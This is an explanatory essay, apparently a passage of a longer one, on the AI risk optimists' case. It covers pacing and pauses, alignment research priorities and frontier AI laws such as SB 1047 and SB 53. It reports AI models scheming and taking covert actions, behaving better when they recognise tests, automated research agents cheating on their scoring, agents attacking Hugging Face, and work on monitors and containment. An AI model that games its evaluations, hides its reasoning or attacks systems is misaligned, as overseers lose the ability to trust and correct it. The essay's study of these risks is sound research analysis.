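Her argument is also in some tension with her view that sudden leaps are unlikely in normal conditions, which she holds partly because extra computation brings diminishing returns. Those diminishing returns would also limit the jump after a pause. She can answer that even a moderate jump is riskier than steady progress, but then her case against a short pause depends on a moderate danger, which the benefits of safety work done during the pause might outweigh.

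### The calls for slower progress in 2026

By 2026 models were far stronger than GPT-4, and the premise that alignment research needs strong models had become a reason to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so testing alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

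AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had changed his mind. He proposed that training continue throughout while companies gave independent evaluators the same access as employees and democratic countries agreed on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, then sought an understanding with authoritarian governments.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, requests government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The letter's request is modest, since a government would need such tools before it could enforce any slowdown.

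Like Altman, Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An optimist would consider this a poor compromise, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies, developers would not learn from how the public used them, and the eventual release would bring a larger jump in capabilities.

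President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is a blunter form of Belrose's third premise, with the emphasis on national power. Alberto also reports that the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. That suspicion is understandable, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he also wants to restrict the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy.

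### What the company halts can show

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was not caused by a security incident, and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company held back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security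 work, and planned to move more than 100 others.

These halts are good evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. Two leading companies stopped valuable work though no law required it, and both put the time to use. In 2023, Karnofsky said that theft of model weights, among other problems, would have no quick fix. Three years later, Anthropic was delaying a training run because of it.

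The six-week halt is poor evidence that a pause can last. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, no company can stop on its own for the year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. The halt also provides little evidence about the overhang, because at Belrose's rate hardware improves by only about 3% in six weeks. However, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged this would make up for part of the delay. So some progress accumulates during a halt, as Belrose predicted.

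Outsiders also can do little to check what happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It also notes that new Claude models kept appearing, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. In its October filing to investors, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes some delay was real.

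Independent evaluators could help, but thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If inspection is this difficult at companies that asked for it, it would be much harder at a company or in a country that wanted to hide something.

Both companies now want shared rules. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* calls using AI to design better AI the biggest question in this debate, and Amodei's legislative proposal addresses it. Under the proposal, a developer that trains a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. Safety researchers can use the new model during the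 wait, so this kind of pause largely avoids Belrose's first objection. But it requires someone to decide what counts as safety research, and for now Anthropic makes that decision for itself.

OpenAI's proposal resembles a conditional pause, because developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

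The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic did not test the fears about a global pause. Both companies chose to stop and could resume when they liked, so their researchers had little reason to evade the halt or move abroad, and no government gained new powers that it might refuse to give up.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. A pause that included every relevant country would remove the first reason but not the other two. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause.

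## Research priorities when alignment looks tractable

Belrose's first objection to a pause, that alignment researchers need strong models to work on, also applies to safety funding. If alignment is tractable, most of that funding should go to experiments on existing models. An experiment can give an answer within hours or days, whereas a theory about future systems may go untested for years. A partial fix is worth having because developers can improve on it in the next model. A model that is good enough at research can also help align its successor.

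### Leike's modest goal

Jan Leike made a detailed case for this approach in December 2022, when he led alignment research at OpenAI. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) argued that people only had to build an automated alignment researcher, a model that could make faster progress on alignment than they could, and align it well enough to be useful. They did not have to solve alignment once and for all. Leike added that the model could work without internet access or persistent memory, and that people could discard any of its work they could not check.

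Leike also thought language models had made the problem easier. Researchers had once expected to train powerful agents from scratch in games, which would have taught the agents almost nothing about human values. A language model already contains a good deal of knowledge about what people want, and a little training can change its behavior a lot. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions using about 50,000 human comparisons, and people rated its answers as highly as those of a model more than 100 times larger.

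The plan works only if checking research is easier than doing it. Leike's evidence included peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Separate committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That figure overstates how reliable the reviewers are, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree about 63% of the time. Leike himself raised the worse problem that an author may want to deceive the reviewer. A malicious model could plant a hidden flaw in another model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know about this method would miss the flaw.

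### Planning for three scenarios

Anthropic defended a similar preference for experiments three months later, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), without assuming that alignment would be tractable. It described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system more intelligent than its makers, so nobody should build one. Anthropic aimed most of its work at the intermediate scenarios, where research could make the most difference. It said that if the evidence pointed to a pessimistic scenario, it would warn others and try to help prevent the development of dangerous systems.

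Anthropic uses "alignment capabilities" to mean new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" to mean research into whether those methods succeed and will keep working on stronger models. If alignment is easy, most of the benefit will come from the training methods. The harder it is, the more important alignment science becomes. If alignment proved nearly impossible, the case for halting development would also have to come from alignment science.

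Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios for alignment might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Good test results alone therefore don't prove that alignment is easy, and people who believe it is easy still have reason to fund research that could prove them wrong.

Anthropic argued that safety research needs frontier models, because some dangers may appear only near human-level ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic sells such models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also acknowledged that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

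### Training models from feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces much of the human judgment with AI judgment. A model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and then a model uses the same principles to choose between pairs of answers.

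Both methods reward answers that look good to a judge. If the judge makes a mistake, the model can learn the mistake, and a capable model may learn to mislead the judge.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, teaches a model to reason over a written safety specification. Developers give the model the specification along with a request, and it reasons about which rules apply before it answers. Another model filters out answers that follow the rules poorly. Developers then remove the specification from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being given them. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards answers that comply with the specification.

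In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, tried this method against scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how they taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

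But a model may behave well only because it recognizes a test. After the training, the models' reasoning mentioned more often that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the roughly thirtyfold drop in covert actions may therefore come from models getting better at spotting tests, but these results don't show how much. The researchers also found that some serious failures remained.

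Leike, who moved to Anthropic in 2024, considers the problem manageable. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he writes that Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made its model Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect it was being tested. The finished model was less suspicious and less misaligned. Anthropic also ran automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third scores the result. These scores improved greatly over six months of 2025, and a few sets of training data and prompts reduced one type of misbehavior, agentic misalignment, to almost zero. Leike wrote this in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. His evidence is also mostly about his own company's models, and he calls the audits a very imperfect measure.

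### Supervising work that people cannot check

Leike describes present alignment work as "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise models once people can't supervise them unaided. One approach is to train a model to point out flaws in an answer, so a person only has to judge the criticism. In an OpenAI experiment that Leike cites, people found 50% more flaws with this help. In another approach, two models argue against each other in front of a judge. In recursive reward modeling, people judge a task with AI assistance, train a better model on those judgments, and use that model to help judge harder tasks.

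Assistance is less useful when a model can't explain the basis for its answers. Leike imagines a system that predicts how drugs affect the body but can't give its reasons. People would have to run trials, which might miss side effects that develop slowly. He would throw out work that comes without evidence, even if some of it is right, and he thinks alignment research can do without it. This is a sensible rule for research code, but it limits how much a superhuman researcher could contribute. In his 2026 post, Leike admits that Anthropic had made little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, despite focusing on them for a good part of 2025.

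Researchers who study weak-to-strong generalization accept that supervisors will make mistakes, and try to get a model to outperform its supervisor anyway. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of the human. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on correct answers, then used its flawed answers to train the much stronger GPT-4. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on correct answers. They reported the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

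PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The student is the strong model trained on the supervisor's flawed answers, and the ceiling is the score of the same model trained on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. On standard language tasks, Burns and colleagues reached a PGR of nearly 80% with a training adjustment that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to real alignment work, the ordinary training method recovered only about 10%.

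This experiment let researchers study how to supervise superhuman models before any existed. But human errors may differ from a small model's. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a strong model may imitate human mistakes more easily than those of GPT-2.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could let researchers check a model without relying only on its behavior. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out which calculations inside a network produce that behavior, as a programmer might reverse engineer unfamiliar software. If this succeeded, it would answer the main objection to Belrose's white box argument, which is that developers can read every number in a model without knowing what the numbers do. One obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores several unrelated concepts in the same components.

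In 2023, Anthropic called interpretability research "a big, risky bet". Its reason was that a model that passes even very hard tests may be well aligned or may be deceiving its testers, and that telling which would be very difficult with interpretability and nearly impossible without it. Less complete tools can still help. For example, Anthropic used methods that look inside a model to estimate how much its audits had been affected by the model recognizing that it was being tested.

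### The automated researchers of 2026

OpenAI adopted much of Leike's plan in 2023. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he described the goal of solving superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. OpenAI had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to that goal. It dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, after Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever left. Leike reported in January 2026 that Claude was writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

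Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the best test so far of automated alignment research, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Once an automated monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the model, and the agent posted the result where all five could read it. The agents could repeat this process for up to 48 hours.

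Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's performance and a perfect result. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one benchmark got zero overall. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

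The leading methods reduced all ten failures, including on an extra benchmark the agents never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always beat the original model in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. But some fixes were quite limited. In one comparison on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they could not, though the researchers ran each condition only once.

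Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. On the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a fair contest. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, or about four per failure, and had no chance to improve them after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raises it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. The cost comparison is more useful to a funder. An agent cost about $4 per hour in AI inference and a person cost $150, but the agent's figure excludes the cost of training the models.

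A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but a few agents tried to disguise a forbidden method. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from the detected cheating. The true rate may be higher, and the researchers warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could tamper with the scoring.

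In a further experiment, a slightly weaker model helped align a stronger one, as Leike's plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released version, and needed only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

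All ten failures came with ways to measure them, but automated researchers have nothing to optimize against a failure that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that misbehaved during internal use in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and training, then restored limited access. Optimists expect this kind of feedback from iterative deployment, but the failures had to happen before anyone could write tests for them.

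A reader who replied to Leike's 2026 post pointed out that human scientists make different mistakes and correct one another, whereas copies of one model may miss the same errors. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating. Using a different company's model for the checks would be an easy improvement, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

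### When safety research also improves capability

Much of this research also makes models more capable or useful. RLHF made chatbots less likely to give harmful answers and much easier to sell. Optimists see this as an advantage, because companies will pay for safety that customers want even if no law requires it. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2023, when it defended RLHF as real safety research. Later safety methods built on RLHF, and its commercial value might encourage other developers to invest in safety.

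But capability-linked work may also bring dangerous systems closer. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a post from March 2022 in which Leike conceded that a system able to automate alignment research might closely resemble one that speeds up AI progress even more. Alignment and capabilities research share much of the same daily work, such as writing code and training models. Leike later answered that companies would automate AI research anyway, and that automation would let them move computing power from capabilities to alignment whenever alignment fell behind. Moving computing power would be easier than retraining staff, but a company in a close race may still choose not to do it.

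Funders also risk paying for safety progress that would have happened without them. Richard Ren and colleagues examined this risk in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning to give each of dozens of models a single capability score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Many followed it closely. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. But more capable models tended to get worse safety scores on a test of dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general gain in capability as progress on safety.

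If models become more truthful simply because they become more capable, that is good news for risk optimists, but also a reason not to spend a safety budget on truthfulness. The same applies to the view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. However, correlations across models don't show that every safety method is really a capability method. Chen and colleagues compared each small model before and after about half an hour of training, so a general rise in capability is unlikely to explain their results.

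Companies have good commercial reasons to fix common faults that annoy customers, but weaker ones to study very rare failures or publish evidence that their own safety methods don't work. Public and charitable funders can therefore add more in the last two areas, although they also have to weigh them against work on present harms.

### What pessimists would fund

Tractability can even be an argument for spending less on alignment research. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

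The opposing view also has support inside the companies. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of an internal Anthropic document, grants that most current models are fairly well aligned. An optimist commented on it that alignment is easier than expected because people can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. The commenter wanted Anthropic to continue its work and most other people to do something else, which would leave Anthropic largely responsible for checking its own methods.

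Pessimists doubt that lessons from current models will apply to systems that people can't understand. Leike discusses an objection common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers alignment extremely hard. On this view, good alignment research requires general planning skill, so a model that could do it would already be too dangerous to run. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to fund automated researchers. MIRI spent years on mathematical theories of how ideal agents reason, but since 2024 it has prioritized policy work and public warnings aimed at halting AI development. A funder who agreed would pay for ways to verify an international halt, and perhaps for theorists to work on alignment during it.

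Other researchers prepare for alignment to fail. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research set out one such approach, AI control, in 2023. Developers assume that a model may be trying to deceive them and look for ways to get useful work from it safely, such as having a weaker but more trusted model check its output. Control also appeals to many optimists, because it would let an automated researcher work before anyone had proved it trustworthy.

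### Safety cases and readable reasoning

OpenAI has moved in this direction since the Hugging Face attack. On September 28, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and safety-critical industries have long relied on them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI accepts that it may not be able to make its own as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Leike asked for something similar in 2022, writing that developers always bear the burden of showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned.

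The guidelines call for evidence that researchers are only beginning to learn how to produce. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often models recognize that they are being tested and set limits beyond which a training run cannot proceed. They should also prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that lost points for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to cheat without writing it down. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜, 2026) adds that another employee would write a dissenting report on each safety case, and that any senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments to find out which part of the training caused the misbehavior.

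This makes alignment science more valuable relative to new training methods. A developer could not support a safety case with a higher benchmark score alone, because the model may have recognized the benchmark. The rules would also slow the feedback that makes empirical work attractive, because some experiments would have to wait for approval.

Reduced monitorability is a more serious problem for the research program. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that stronger models have proved harder to monitor, so OpenAI wants monitorability to be the main test for passing the first of its proposed capability thresholds.

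Several of the optimists' best results depend on reasoning that people or monitors can read. Apollo Research and OpenAI used this reasoning to discover that models recognized when they were being tested, and Chen and colleagues used it to detect cheating by their automated researchers. If models' written reasoning becomes less predictive of their behavior, researchers will learn less from each experiment just as they hand more of the work to AI.

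OpenAI wrote in November that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their test environments. Strong containment is compatible with optimism about alignment, because it gives developers time to correct a model before it can do much damage. But developers cannot use containment to check whether the correction worked. They need readable reasoning or tests that models cannot recognize as tests, so research on both should come before further improvements on the existing benchmarks.

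## The case against compute caps, licensing and frontier AI laws

A government that rejects a pause can still restrict AI development by capping the size of training runs, requiring licenses, or placing duties on the companies that build frontier models. Many risk optimists oppose all three, mainly because they think the law should govern what people do with AI rather than the models themselves.

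### Regulating uses instead of models

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, compares AI models to electric motors. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so Ng would regulate those products and not the motor. Much of the law already works this way. A bank that illegally refuses loans breaks lending law whatever software it used, and the officials who supervise banks know far more about lending than an AI office would. Yann LeCun likewise wants governments to regulate applications, not research and development. He argues that developers will stop building if they are held responsible for everything other people do with their models.

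A rule about how AI is used works only if it can deter or stop the user. Someone planning a biological attack is already willing to break the law against murder, so governments look for ways to step in earlier. Harm can also begin before any customer has the model, as in the Hugging Face attack. Ng could argue that a company's own testing is a use and should be regulated as one, but that rule would apply to developers and look a lot like the frontier laws he opposes.

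LeCun and Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, also object to restraining people to prevent harms that nobody has observed. LeCun has likened early AI safety rules to regulating transoceanic jet travel in 1925, before anyone had built a jet airliner. Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", in which people may try new things unless their opponents can show serious harm. He stresses that precaution also harms people, though they are hard to count because the products that would have helped them never appear. This is a strong objection to a cap or a license, either of which can stop work. It has much less force against a duty to publish safety plans and report accidents, which wouldn't stop any work and would produce some of the evidence Thierer asks for.

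### Licensing and incumbents

In May 2023, Sam Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. Marc Andreessen responded the next month in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old account of Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers got rich from the ban. In his version, the Baptists are AI safety campaigners and the bootleggers are executives who want a government-approved cartel, protected from startups and open-source competitors. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for lawyers and safety tests, but a startup may not survive the wait for approval.

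The officials who grant licenses would also have lopsided incentives. They would be blamed if a model they approved did harm, but few people would notice if they delayed a useful one. There is no equivalent of a crash test for general-purpose models, so officials would have to rely heavily on their own judgment, which would give them great power over the industry.

A legislature can exempt small developers, but a startup would lose the exemption once it grew large enough to challenge the leading companies, which is when those companies would most want protection from it.

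Andreessen's account fits OpenAI's position in 2023 better than its more recent one. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint called for mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, but OpenAI did not want the office to "approve or block deployments". Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the Trump White House, feared that licensing would arrive gradually. When President Trump ordered voluntary testing that June, Ball said the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", according to Transformer. This is only a prediction, but a government that already receives models before release could fairly easily add a veto.

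### How a compute threshold ages

Most frontier AI laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of parameters by six times the number of tokens (the pieces of text in the training data). By this estimate, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens would take about 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. A developer can make this estimate before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

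But computation is an input, and developers keep learning to get more from it. Suppose the computation needed for a fixed capability falls threefold each year. If a model sits exactly at 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years developers can match it with

10^26 / 3^t operations.

A matching model could therefore fall below the threshold almost immediately. It would need about 9% less computation than the threshold after one month, and 3.3 × 10^25 operations after a year. The requirement would fall to a tenth of the threshold in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3) and to a hundredth in 4.2. To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year. Hardware also gets cheaper. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as Nora Belrose assumed in her case against a pause, the two trends together will reduce the cost of a $100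 million capability to about $6 million in two years.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad over time. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be a sixteenth of the largest run's size in two years, and the law will begin to cover ordinary products. Training computation is also an incomplete measure of capability. It leaves out the computation a model uses while working on an answer, and a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one can be more capable than its own training total suggests.

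These problems are worse for a compute cap than for a reporting threshold, because a cap that misses a dangerous model fails at its whole purpose, while a reporting rule that misses a model leaves officials uninformed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would prohibit training above 10^24 operations. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap ineffective. Matthew Barnett warned about this kind of widening enforcement.

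### Thresholds as a filter, and rules for companies

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. The threshold identifies models that deserve a closer look, and tests of their capabilities then determine whether stricter duties apply. Nearly every university and startup can quickly tell that it is exempt. The filter is most useful against new dangers, which are likely to appear first in the largest models. It is of little use once models trained with less compute catch up, but by then officials should have learned something from the earlier models.

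Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate large developers as companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Many of the risks that concern them depend on how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its model weights and what it does with unreleased models. A company could not escape such a rule by keeping its training runs just under a compute threshold. The rule would also spare startups, which should ease Andreessen's fear of a cartel. Its main gap is that it would miss a small team that discovered a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

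The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, combines the two approaches. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have heavier duties, including a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to permanently retain an outside verifier. The responsible official could raise these thresholds by rule, but Trahan's office mentions no power to lower them, so the official could adjust them for larger training runs but not for cheaper ones.

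### SB 1047

Opponents made most of these arguments against California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to shut down every copy it controlled. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill would also have required annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours. If a violation led to harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of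 the computation used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

Critics thought the liability would affect open releases much as licensing would, although no official had to approve a model in advance. Under the bill, if someone spent less than $10 million modifying a covered model, the original company kept its duties for the modified version. But a company cannot supervise those versions, and a free release brings in little revenue to offset even a small chance of an enormous claim. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the image database ImageNet, warned in *Fortune* that developers would hold back. Universities and small companies, which the bill did not regulate directly, would then lose the models they build on. Ng called it a basic mistake to regulate the technology instead of its applications.

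Supporters, including Yoshua Bengio, answered that SB 1047 required reasonable care and did not make developers liable for every misuse. Negligence law already lets victims sue careless companies, so much of the legal risk existed without the bill. This is a good answer to the claim that the bill would have made open release impossible, but it doesn't fully resolve Li's concern. Nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable care for a model that strangers can retrain, and cautious lawyers might have advised against release for that reason alone.

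Wiener had already made concessions. Amendments in August removed a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and required developers to take reasonable care rather than provide "reasonable assurance" of safety. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also said it could give the public false confidence. But he rejected the idea that California should wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he sided with the bill's critics without accepting the optimists' view of the risk.

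### The laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other experts for advice. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and that September he signed SB 53, which contains all three. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 follow much the same pattern. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state measures with a federal draft and finds that their definitions largely match.

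| | Who bears the main duties | Audits | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Annual | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
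| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | None | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53 | Independent | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |

The later laws dealt with the objection about liability. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, does not ban the release of risky models, and creates no new duty to prevent harm by people who modify them. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before the law took effect. The revenue test spares small companies. Ball, who had fought SB 1047, praised SB 53's drafters for their restraint.

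All three laws still begin at 10^26 operations, so they don't answer the objection to regulating models or Newsom's own complaint about small, specialized models. SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, because its main duties also depend on the developer's revenue. His change of mind makes more sense as a judgment about burdens, since an imprecise threshold is easier to accept when it requires companies to publish documents than when it exposes them to liability for a disaster. Supporters of SB 1047 can fairly reply that a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a poor safety plan and following it.

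### Principle, commercial interest and campaign money

Several of the best-known critics had money at stake. LeCun worked for Meta, which was releasing open-weight models. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI companies and backed a startup that Li co-founded, and Ng runs a fund that builds AI startups. This doesn't weaken the motor analogy, but it is a reason to check whether these critics apply their principle when it goes against their financial interests.

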